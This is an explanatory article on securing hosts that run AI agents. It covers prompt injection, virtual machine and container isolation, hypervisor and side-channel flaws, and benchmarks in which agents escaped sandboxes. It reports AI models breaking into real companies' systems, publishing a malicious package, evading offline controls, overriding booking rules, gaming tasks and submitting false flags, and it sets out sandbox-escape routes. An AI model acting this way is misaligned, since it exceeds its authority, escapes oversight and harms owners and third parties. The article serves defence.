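# AI agent hosts as privileged infrastructure: patching, separation and the limits of virtual machines

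## What an agent host is and why it counts as privileged

An AI agent host is the machine on which an AI agent runs its commands, together with the software that controls that machine. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open a file, run a program, browse a website or call an online service, then look at the result and choose the next step. Companies use agents to fix bugs, answer support tickets and look after servers, and the access they grant has grown quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude, Anthropic's model, enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

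An agent host, the machine an AI agent runs on, matters at least as much to safety as the model, though most discussion concerns the model. The host holds the files the agent works on, often the passwords and keys it uses, and a network connection to other machines. Anyone who takes over the agent can use all of these. Microsoft therefore tells companies, in its guidance on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent program, to treat agent hosts as privileged, a label security teams normally reserve for systems that control other systems.

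### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot run commands by itself. The program around it, the harness, sends the model its task, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies and passes back the result, repeating this until the task is done. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as this whole loop and the harness as the scaffold that manages it. The agent host is where the commands run, while the model itself usually runs on the provider's servers.

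Every computer has a kernel, the core of its operating system. The kernel allocates memory and processor time and determines which programs can access which files and devices, so code that controls the kernel controls everything else on that computer.

Containers and virtual machines are two common ways to isolate a program from the rest of a machine. A container gives the program its own restricted view of files and network. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container relies on the kernel of the machine underneath. (NIST is the US standards agency.) A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system and kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical machine among several virtual ones and keeps them apart. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli,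 2018) calls the virtual machines guests and the physical machine the host. A hypervisor can run directly on the hardware, as is usual in data centres, or on top of an ordinary operating system, as on a laptop.

"Host" therefore has two meanings that can conflict, because an agent host may be a guest virtual machine. In that case, the hypervisor and the physical machine below it are also part of the agent host, since they control the guest.

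### How an agent host turns hostile

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The paper argues that this flaw differs from older ones that look similar, such as SQL injection, which programmers can fix permanently because a database can keep instructions and data strictly apart. A language model predicts the next piece of text without any internal separation between the two. Developers can make prompt injection harder, but they may never eliminate it, so David C advises planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the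 agent's tools.

On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the success rate was 5–6%. The single-try rate can mislead because an agent that reads the open web or a public inbox gives attackers as many tries as they like, which makes the second figure more relevant to its host.

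An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing its task in a way nobody intended, which is called specification gaming. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause reboots. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

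Other cases are much worse. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blames the models as well as the misconfiguration. It found "recklessness", a readiness to keep working at the task even when this could cause harm, and a habit of explaining away evidence that the targets were real. These models had been told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But open internet access was enough for the harm to spread beyond the exercise. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline, without needing a misconfiguration of that kind, according to OpenAI's *The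 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A harness can also have ordinary software bugs, which attackers can exploit without manipulating the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, and immediately ran a command in those settings. Better model training would not have prevented this. Anthropic's fix was to delay reading project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

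A careless user, an inventive model or an attacker can each make the machine run commands its owner does not want, with whatever access the machine has. Anthropic concludes that if a credential never enters the environment where the agent works, nothing there can leak it.

### What "privileged" means

A system is privileged if it can change other systems, because those systems are then only as safe as it is. This test works better for agents than checking for administrator rights, since many agents run as ordinary users and can still do enormous damage.

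Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* sets out the standard statement of this idea, the "clean source principle". Anything that controls an object is a "security dependency" of that object and has to be at least as trustworthy as the object itself. Petri, an IT news site, applies the principle to a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and checks logins across a Windows network. A domain controller depends on its administrators' accounts and workstations. An attacker who controls one of those workstations can wait for the administrator to sign in and then act with the administrator's powers, even if the server room is locked.

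If A can change B and B can change C, an attacker who controls A can also reach C. Microsoft notes that a typical company has many thousands of these control relationships, that they form chains and sometimes loops, and that attackers use automated tools to search them for a path. Privileged infrastructure is therefore any system whose compromise gives control of many others, such as a hypervisor, identity server or deployment system.

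An agent host is privileged because it controls both its guests and whatever its credentials can change. The hypervisor controls each guest's memory, processor time and devices, and its tools can start, pause, copy or move the whole virtual machine. On an ordinary hypervisor, therefore, no security setting inside a guest can protect it from the host. The host's credentials extend its control to other systems. If it holds a key that can delete a database, the database's security depends on the host's, even if the two are on different continents.

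Chandramouli describes the management tools that administrators use to configure a hypervisor, its guests and the virtual network between them. Anyone who can log in to the management console can undo every restriction on the agent's machine. The agent host therefore depends on that console and on each laptop from which an administrator opens it.

A company may give an agent control over its own host without noticing. Suppose the company asks an agent to manage its cloud servers and gives it a key that covers all of them, including the server the agent runs on. The agent can then change the rules that are supposed to confine it, so the confinement depends on the agent's good behaviour.

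### An agent on a developer's laptop

Take a software developer who runs a coding agent on an everyday laptop. The laptop holds a key to the company's cloud account in a file, shows the team's shared drive as a folder, and has a VPN session open, an encrypted connection that places it inside the company network. The agent runs under the developer's own account. It has no administrator password and needs none. If someone hijacks it, this is what falls:

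- The cloud account, as far as the key reaches. The agent can read the key and send it away, after which the attacker can use it from anywhere, even with the laptop switched off. If the key can create and delete servers, the attacker can too.
- The team drive. The attacker can read everything the developer can read and delete or scramble everything the developer can edit. The attacker can also alter a script on the drive and wait for a colleague to run it, which extends the attack to the colleague's machine.
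- Part of the internal network. A VPN session gives reach, which is less than control. Services that trust any request from inside the network fall at once. The rest now face an attacker who could not previously get to them.
- The laptop itself, including source code, saved logins and the files that run whenever the developer opens a terminal. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns about those startup files in particular: an agent that can merely write to them gets its commands executed later by another program.

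In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking various agents and found keys left in many places, including code repositories, command histories and configuration files.

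Suppose the same agent runs on a fresh virtual machine that has a copy of one project but no keys, shared drive or VPN. The same hijack would succeed just as often, but the attacker would get only the project copy, some computing time and whatever the machine's network connection allows. The developer could then delete the machine and start another. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, endorsed similar advice in August 2026. It said that unattended coding agents should run in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, with restricted outgoing traffic and no access to home directories or cloud credentials.

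It is hard to keep an agent host free of credentials, because the software that runs the agent needs them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of its hosted agent service in which the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote all shared one container. A prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the access tokens there could open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers considered issuing weaker tokens, but decided against it because they would have had to guess what an increasingly capable model could not do with one. Instead, they moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox where the code runs.

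### An agent with no administrator rights

The definition is harder to apply to an agent that runs on an empty machine but whose work goes live automatically. The agent writes code. An automated system tests it, packages it as a container image and sends the image to a registry, the store from which servers fetch their software. The registry then triggers deployment, and the new version starts running. This is ordinary automation, which Chandramouli and colleagues described in 2017 as a way to release software faster.

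Judged by what it can control, this agent is highly privileged, even though its list of permissions looks harmless because it cannot log in to any production server. It can change the code those servers run, and the tests are the only check on its changes. If it can also edit the tests, there is no check. Its host is therefore a security dependency of the whole production system and needs a matching level of protection.

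In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used its output alone to affect machines on which it had no rights. It opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. A public repository differs from a company's internal pipeline, but an agent can gain control through either one by producing something that other machines run.

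A checkpoint can change whether a host counts as privileged if it can block the agent's work and the agent cannot alter it. Human review can be such a checkpoint if the reviewer reads the work. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Approving commands differs from reviewing code, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a reviewer who faces a hundred agent-written changes a day is in a similar position.

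This definition is very broad. By the same reasoning, every junior programmer whose code ships controls production, and so does every volunteer who maintains a library that the company uses. Microsoft does not claim that companies can deal with all of this. It ranks a rigorous review of every supplier's components below its other measures, and recommends it mainly to organisations with highly sophisticated enemies. The control test is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for classifying them as privileged or not. The ranking depends on how many other systems each one can change and what can stop a bad change before it reaches them. An agent that drafts memos for a person to read ranks near the bottom. The agent with automatic deployment ranks near the top, beside the build server. It ranks above a junior programmer with the same pipeline because, unlike the programmer, it can end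 up following instructions in a stranger's bug report.

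## How a virtual machine isolates and what it leaves connected

Companies that take the security of an agent host seriously usually start by moving the agent into a virtual machine. This removes a large class of attacks, because code in the guest can no longer call the host's kernel directly. But the agent still has to fetch packages, save files and reach the model, so every guest keeps some connections to its host, and software on the host has to read whatever arrives over them.

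Most of the examples below use KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Wilhelm, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, wrote in 2021 that almost all large cloud providers except Microsoft's Azure ran on it. KVM relies on a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), to set up each guest and supply its virtual disk, network card and other devices. The usual VMM is QEMU, which Red Hat describes as a regular process that Linux schedules like any other.

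### How the processor confines a guest

When a program in the guest opens a file or starts another program, it calls the guest's own kernel, and the host's kernel takes no part. An agent that exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel becomes administrator of the guest, but it still has to find a way into the host.

The processor keeps the guest's memory separate by translating each address twice, using two sets of page tables. The guest's kernel maintains the first set, which maps a program's virtual addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory. The hypervisor maintains the second, which Intel calls extended page tables and which maps those results to the machine's actual memory. A hijacked guest kernel can write anything into its own tables, but it cannot edit the hypervisor's, so no address it makes up should lead to memory belonging to the host or another guest.

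Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest attempts an operation that would affect something beyond itself, such as writing to a device's control register, the processor stops running the guest and switches to KVM. This switch is called a VM exit. KVM handles some exits itself and passes the rest to QEMU, and then the guest resumes. Each exit makes the host run code on values that the guest chose. The host's attack surface is all the code that an untrusted party can send input to in this way.

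Devices make up most of what still connects a virtual machine to its host. QEMU can imitate real hardware, including the quirks of old network cards, but this takes a lot of code. Virtio, the common alternative, is a simpler standard designed for virtual machines. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes how it works. The guest and the host share some memory. To make a request, the guest's driver writes it into a buffer, adds a descriptor with the buffer's address and length to a queue, and signals the host. Code on the host finds the buffer, carries out the request and signals back.

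### One packet and one file

Suppose the agent installs a package, and the installer sends a request to a download server. The guest's kernel wraps the request in a network packet. In the standard arrangement, as Oracle describes it, the packet then takes this route:

1. The guest's network driver puts the packet in the shared queue and writes to a "doorbell" register, which causes a VM exit. KVM works out which device the guest signalled and wakes QEMU.
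2. QEMU's queue code reads the descriptor and locates the packet in guest memory. The guest wrote the address and the length, so QEMU has to check both.
3. QEMU's virtual network card reads a header in front of the packet, where the guest can request extra processing, such as having a large packet split up.
4. QEMU writes the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network port in the host's kernel. The TAP driver accepts it and passes it to the kernel's networking code, a path that openEuler's *Analysis of the virtio-net Technology* (2020) traces function by function.
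5. The host's networking code, with any firewall or virtual switch, reads the packet's addresses and forwards it to the physical network card.

A single packet has now passed through five pieces of host code, two in QEMU and three in the kernel. The reply returns by the same route into empty buffers that the guest supplies, so the guest also influences where QEMU writes.

This route is slow because, without optimisations, each packet sent and answered requires two exits and two switches into QEMU. Many installations therefore use vhost-net, which moves the queue handling from QEMU into a thread in the host's kernel. Oracle lists the kernel's larger attack surface as one drawback of vhost-net. A variant called vhost-user moves the work to a separate process outside the kernel, but that process needs full access to the guest's memory. Oracle considers the slower standard arrangement good enough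 for general-purpose machines, which probably include those running an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model.

To read a file on its virtual disk, the guest's kernel looks up the name, checks the permissions and works out which disk blocks hold the data. The host is involved only if those blocks are not already in the guest's memory. In that case, the guest's disk driver queues a request for them and signals, and KVM wakes QEMU as before. QEMU's queue code reads the descriptor. QEMU's virtual disk then reads the block number and length, checks that the requested range lies within the disk, and converts it to a position in the disk image, a large file on the host. QEMU reads that part of the image through the host kernel's file system and storage driver, and copies the result into the guest's buffer.

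The host code receives a block number and never handles the file's name or permissions, so an attacker has few ways to exploit it. An administrator who mounts the disk image on the host, for example to rescue a file, loses this advantage because the host's kernel then has to parse a whole file system that the guest wrote.

With a shared folder, the guest sends names, paths and commands such as "rename" and "delete" to a program on the host, which applies them to real files. That program must ensure that no path leads outside the folder, which is harder than checking whether a number is too large.

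### What each kind of isolation exposes

Products for running agents use several kinds of isolation besides full virtual machines. A useful way to compare them is by which host code the agent's code can send input to.

| Isolation | What the agent's code can send input to | What an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The host kernel's system calls, apart from any that the settings block | One usable flaw in the host's kernel, or a loose setting |
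| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, with limited access to the real one | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | KVM and a few virtual devices | A flaw in KVM, or one in the VMM plus a way out of its restrictions |
| Full virtual machine | KVM, many virtual devices and any added conveniences | The same, with far more device code to search |

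Linux has more than 300 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of them by default, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. An operator can block more and remove other privileges, but the host's kernel still handles every call that is allowed.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. Anthropic puts the cost at almost nothing for pure computation and at roughly double the time for simple calls, but at 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. Compiling software and installing packages involve a lot of that, so coding agents are among the worse candidates for gVisor on speed. Its own code can have flaws too, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work that found some in its networking.

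A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few virtual devices. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is the usual example. Having fewer devices makes the VMM smaller but leaves KVM in place. Wilhelm pointed out that an attack on KVM alone can work regardless of which VMM the target uses, so a microVM gives much less protection against a KVM flaw than against a device flaw.

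*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, ranks containers below microVMs but does not rank macOS's built-in sandbox against them, because the order depends on the attacker's goal. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent", provided the operator configures them correctly. Correct configuration matters more than the choice between them. A full virtual machine with every convenience feature turned on can easily be less secure for running an agent than a strict container, because the container's owner has at least decided what goes in.

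The sandboxes that come with coding agents tend to be lighter than any of these virtual machines. Prasakis classes those in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as relying on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. They are still much better than no sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey of personal contacts and fellow students, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox.

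### Flaws in the VMM and flaws in the kernel

An escape happens when code in a guest gains control of something on the host. The severity depends on which part of the host the attacker reaches.

If the flaw is in a virtual device, the attacker gains control of the QEMU process, which Linux can restrict. QEMU's security documentation tells operators to expect such flaws and plan for them. The process should have only the privileges it needs and no access to anything the guest could not already use. An attacker who takes over a process restricted this way gains very little and needs a second flaw to go further.

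Many people run QEMU with far more access than this. When a developer starts it from a terminal, it runs under the developer's account, so an escaped agent can read the developer's files. The developer may also belong to the group that manages virtual machines through libvirt, a common Linux tool. Red Hat (2025) warns that membership in this group is equivalent to root, the unrestricted Linux administrator account.

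A flaw in KVM can put the attacker in the host's kernel, where restrictions on a process no longer help. In 2021, Wilhelm published what Wilhelm believed was the first account of a breakout through KVM alone. Until then, every public exploit against this kind of virtual machine had gone through QEMU. The flaw was in the code for nested virtualization, which lets a guest run guests of its own. KVM checked some settings in the guest's memory, then read them again after the guest had had a chance to change them. Few real systems were at risk, because the flaw became exploitable only in version 5.10 of the kernel and Linux developers fixed it about five months later. Turning off nested virtualization, which KVM enables by default, would also have stopped the attack.

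In 2026 one researcher, Kim, published two more KVM escapes within about a month, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. ITScape, in June, affected Arm processors. Its flaw was in the virtual interrupt controller, one of the few devices that KVM keeps in the kernel for speed. Januscape, in July, affected Intel and AMD machines through a flaw that had been in KVM for 16 years, and nested virtualization was again the way in. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, told Ubuntu users that the fix has to go into the host's kernel, and that until it arrived they could turn nested virtualization off. Updating the guest does not help. (Both kinds of flaw figure in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), where an AI agent crashed its host through Januscape and then got out through libslirp, a networking library that QEMU uses.)

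Januscape also shows why permissions inside the guest matter. Attackers had to be able to load a kernel module or start a different kernel there, which normally requires root. Many people give an agent root in its virtual machine because the machine is disposable, but root also lets the agent send the hypervisor input that an ordinary user cannot. Withholding root adds a step to an escape but does not prevent one, since the agent may first find a flaw in the guest's kernel. Few agents need nested virtualization either, with exceptions such as those that test software in emulators.

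### Connections added for convenience

A bare virtual machine is awkward for a person to use, so desktop virtualization products offer extra connections between the guest and the host, and often turn several on at installation.

- Display. Host code turns the guest's graphics output into a window, so it has to process image sizes, pixel formats and cursor shapes that the guest chose. The guest can also draw a convincing password prompt for the person watching.
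- Clipboard. With sharing on in both directions, whatever the user copies on the host becomes readable in the guest, including a password from a password manager. The guest can also replace text that the user is about to paste into a terminal on the host.
- Shared folders. Besides the path checks, the owner has to think about the contents. Anthropic warns that even a read-only code folder can expose cloud keys, database passwords and package-registry tokens, often in hidden files.
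- User-mode networking. A process on the host converts the guest's packets into the host's own network connections, which spares the user any administrator setup. Older tools such as libslirp implement a full TCP/IP stack to do this, all of it parsing packets from the guest. Red Hat is phasing out libslirp in version 10 of its Linux in favour of passt, a newer tool.
- GPU access. If the guest shares the host's graphics processor, host drivers have to handle commands and small programs from the guest, and those drivers are large. If the guest gets the whole card, it controls hardware that can read and write memory directly, and the host needs a separate mechanism, the IOMMU, to limit which memory the card can reach.
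- Guest tools. These helper programs run in the guest and exchange messages with a service on the host, to resize the screen or copy files across. The host service has to parse the guest's messages.

With user-mode networking, programs in the guest also appear to the network to be running on the host, according to Ubuntu's manual for passt. A company server that accepts connections from the developer's laptop based on its address will therefore accept the agent's connections too. If the laptop has a VPN session open, the agent's connections will normally go through it.

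GPU sharing and the display are dangerous mainly if the host code has a flaw, so patching helps. The clipboard and shared folders can expose secrets even when all the software works as intended. An agent host rarely needs a clipboard, a sound card or a graphical display, because an agent can work through a terminal. The shared folder is harder to give up, since people want to see the agent's work. Copying one project in and the results out takes more effort but doesn't give the agent access to the host's files.

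### Leaks through the processor

Two guests can also leak data to each other without any ordinary software flaw, because they share a processor. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can work out what the cache holds by timing its own memory accesses. An attacker who can steer the predictions can therefore make the processor fetch a secret and then recover it from the timing. Spectre is the most famous of these attacks, which researchers have known about since 2018 and many people considered too delicate to work in real clouds.

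*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, showed that one virtual machine on a public cloud could steal secrets from another on the same host. The team rented virtual machines from Google and Amazon as ordinary customers, with both companies' permission, and attacked only their own machines. On Google's cloud, they extracted a web server's private encryption key from a neighbouring guest in 15 hours on average. The attack combined two weaknesses reported in January 2018, one publicly and the other only to Intel, which the industry had come to regard as fixed. According to VUSec, the group behind the work, the fixes for older processors blocked known attacks but did not remove the underlying causes. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks. Both companies have since installed a patch, and Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000.

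The same technique worked on Amazon's cloud but leaked nothing sensitive. Amazon had removed guests' memory from its hypervisor's own page tables, so the hypervisor had no guest data to leak. This protected customers against an attack that nobody had yet published, which the specific fixes had not done.

VMScape, an attack made public in September 2025, targets the VMM. According to the researchers' summary on Openwall (2025), the branch predictor in every AMD Zen processor up to Zen 5 failed to distinguish between the host's code and the guest's, so a guest could influence predictions in QEMU. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes using this to read an unmodified QEMU's memory, including disk encryption keys, on a Zen 4 machine. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reported a rate of 32 bytes a second. At that rate, an attacker who has found a typical 32-byte key can read it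 in one second, though reading a gigabyte would take about a year.

Linux already had defences against this kind of attack, but applied them when switching between processes. The kernel's *VMSCAPE* documentation explains that QEMU can run straight after a VM exit, without such a switch. The fix clears the branch predictor before QEMU runs. The documentation also lists several Intel processor generations as affected. Administrators can check a machine's status in `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/vmscape`.

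A newer attack is more relevant to containers. In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented a way for an ordinary program to read kernel memory by timing an interrupt to undo a Spectre defence just after it has run. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they leaked about 5.5 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 2 machine with all default protections on, and read the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. An attack from inside a container would threaten the host's kernel, while one from inside a virtual machine would threaten the guest's kernel instead. Linux has had a fix since June, but AMD's bulletin names neither the patch nor a kernel version, so administrators may struggle to tell whether they have it.

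Attacks can also go from the host into the guest. Some AMD processors offer confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep their contents secret even from the server's operator. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) described an attack that can give control over such machines under certain conditions, and in November The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* page listed two more, Mior and Skyfall, which let a malicious host read the machines' data. These attacks do not help an agent escape, but they weaken the main technology that might have protected a guest from an untrustworthy host.

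For most agent hosts, processor leaks are a smaller worry than a shared folder full of keys, because exploiting them is slow, takes considerable skill and depends on the processor model. But an agent can keep working on one for days, and the skill required is becoming easier to obtain. The most dependable defence is to keep other people's secrets off the physical machine where the agent runs.

### Access the owner has already given

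Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries around an agent. The first, between the sandbox and the host, protects the host's files and programs. The second, between the sandbox and every other machine, protects both the data inside the sandbox and the outside world. Hypervisors, page tables and small VMMs strengthen the first boundary but do almost nothing at the second, where the agent sends its traffic through a connection the owner set up on purpose. Prasakis cites the OpenAI models that reached the internet in July as an example of a failure at the second boundary.

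Airlock puts the agent and the software that enforces its policies in separate hardware-protected virtual machines. The policies are meant to hold even if the agent takes full control of its own virtual machine. But Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised remote services from their guarantees, so if the policy lets the agent post to a code-hosting site, Airlock will also let it post stolen code there.

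Isolation limits what code can break into, but not how it uses access the owner has granted. An agent that holds a key to the production database can delete the database without escaping its virtual machine, even if the isolation is flawless. On the host, the deletion would look like ordinary encrypted traffic.

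## What tests against virtual machines and containers have shown

Researchers can test a sandbox by telling a capable agent to break out of it. Two organisations did this in 2026, and agents got out in both tests. The security company Trail of Bits used an ordinary virtual machine, to see whether an agent could find any way out of a setup that someone actually uses. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used a set of deliberately weakened containers, to see whether an agent could recognise and exploit a hole they knew was there.

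### A virtual machine on a developer's computer

Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits ran the company's test in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the company had preview access. The target was a QEMU/KVM virtual machine of the kind Dinaburg normally uses as a sandbox. Its host ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still gets security updates. The prompt presented the task as a capture-the-flag contest, a common security exercise, in which the agent had to read a "flag" file on the host. The agent worked for about 12 hours with very little guidance from Dinaburg, who mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

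After each success, Dinaburg updated the host and let the agent try again.

| Host software | Where the flaws were | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debian 12, behind on kernel updates | KVM (the Januscape flaw) | The host froze after about an hour |
| Debian 12 with its latest kernel | Two in libslirp, both already fixed by its developers | Escape |
| The same kernel, with QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from their latest source code | Two in KVM, one in QEMU, one in libslirp | Escape |

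Dinaburg counts three escapes, but in the Januscape attempt the agent crashed the host instead of reading the flag. Dinaburg has no doubt that a revised version would have worked, and that seems likely given what the agent did next. Still, it is safer to count two completed escapes and one crash.

The last escape is the most worrying because three of its four flaws were new when the agent found them. Even so, the host was not fully up to date. Dinaburg had rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from source but kept Debian's kernel. Linux developers had already fixed one of the two KVM flaws in the main version of the kernel, but Debian had not picked up the fix because nobody had recognised it as a security matter. A newer kernel would have broken this chain, though nobody knows whether the agent would then have found a replacement, as it had each time before.

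The setup also helped the agent in other ways. It started on the host and logged in to the guest from there, because Dinaburg expected crashes that would have killed an agent inside the guest and did not want each one to end the test. An agent that starts on the host can also look up which software versions it is attacking, while one confined to the guest has to work them out. Dinaburg accepted the risk of cheating because the final exploit could be checked.

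The host also ran with its processor mitigations switched off. The agent noticed this and tried to read the host's memory through the processor, but found the method too unreliable and gave up. Having the mitigations on would have made little difference to either escape.

The test covered one model and one computer, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that a setup many developers would consider careful can fail within a day.

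Some ordinary restrictions stopped the agent. It found a flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can access, kept the agent from reaching the flag. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because Dinaburg had started the virtual machine without a display.

Dinaburg then tested the agent against the microVM software Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, through kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Dinaburg thought it might have escaped with more time, and called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

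In October Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, a follow-up exploit gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker guest. Yibelo had run Firecracker as root and without its jailer, the companion program that removes its privileges, so the demonstration was easier than an attack on a well-run service would be. Amazon said its cloud services were not affected.

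Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that these researchers also used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among other tools, and found the flaw in three days for less than $700 in model fees. People directed the search and checked the results, so it was less autonomous than Dinaburg's test. The researchers leaked host memory on the production systems of Vercel, the cloud company whose bug bounty they had entered, but took full control only of their own lab machines.

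### Containers with known holes

The AI Security Institute's benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, measures how well language models can escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a different known weakness. Eight tasks involve the software that runs an individual container, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers.

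Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is a file in that virtual machine. A model that escapes the container can read the flag, but the virtual machine still separates it from the real host. This was a sensible precaution when the team designed it, although Trail of Bits' agent later escaped from a virtual machine.

The model gets a command line inside the container, usually with root access. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for. It has an internet connection but no search tool, and nobody is watching for attacks. The team ran each model five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per run. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact contents of the flag file, so a model cannot pass by falsely claiming to have escaped. DeepSeek-R1 often tried this, submitting an average of 21 wrong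 flags per run.

A security expert rated the difficulty of the tasks by how long they would take a professional who knows container escapes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models in the original test, had almost identical results:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time for a professional | Typical weakness | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | The container can control Docker or has full privileges | Nearly 100% |
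| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | One permission too many | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A known flaw in the kernel or the container software | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | A known flaw in Kubernetes | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | A known flaw that needs a complex exploit | 0% |

Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 18% of its runs, against about 50% for the two leading models. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27%, but it often stopped early and asked for proof of authorisation, so its score partly reflects willingness as well as ability. A company that chooses a model for its low score should find out whether the model was unable to escape or unwilling to try.

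These results went out of date within months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five tries. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in each of those its own exploit had broken the sandbox, which then stopped responding. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their runs, and roughly half to two-thirds of those failures also involved a broken sandbox. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the newer ones had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. Marchand and colleagues had already found that success rose steadily with the token budget.

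The team counts a crash as a failure because, in a real system, it would alert someone and cut the agent off. By that standard, Dinaburg's Januscape attempt also failed. A crash is harmless only if the sandbox has the machine to itself, because a crash on a shared host also takes down other people's work.

Every container in the benchmark had a security flaw, so the perfect score doesn't indicate how often a model could escape from a well-configured, patched container. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can find new flaws, as Dinaburg's did. Because one model has now solved every task, the benchmark can no longer measure how much later models improve on it.

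The benchmark is more useful as a warning about configuration. Eight of the 18 tasks, including the six easiest, require only a bad configuration, not a software flaw. AISI's summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, notes that such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and quickly built prototypes. The researchers made this kind of mistake themselves when they left default login details on the outer virtual machine. Models used those details in two of the four unplanned escape routes they found during development.

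Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

### Whether virtual machines can be made good enough

Dinaburg concluded that off-the-shelf virtual machines can no longer contain a capable agent because they have too much attack surface. The security writer Schneier (2026) agreed in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this approach "won't work."

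Some engineers who discussed the test online thought this went too far. They argued that an agent needs an actual flaw to break out, however clever it is, that the number of flaws is limited, and that developers can use the same models to find and fix them first. One version of this argument is that QEMU's core is built to resist hostile guests and the agent mostly attacked code outside it, especially libslirp, which users can replace with passt.

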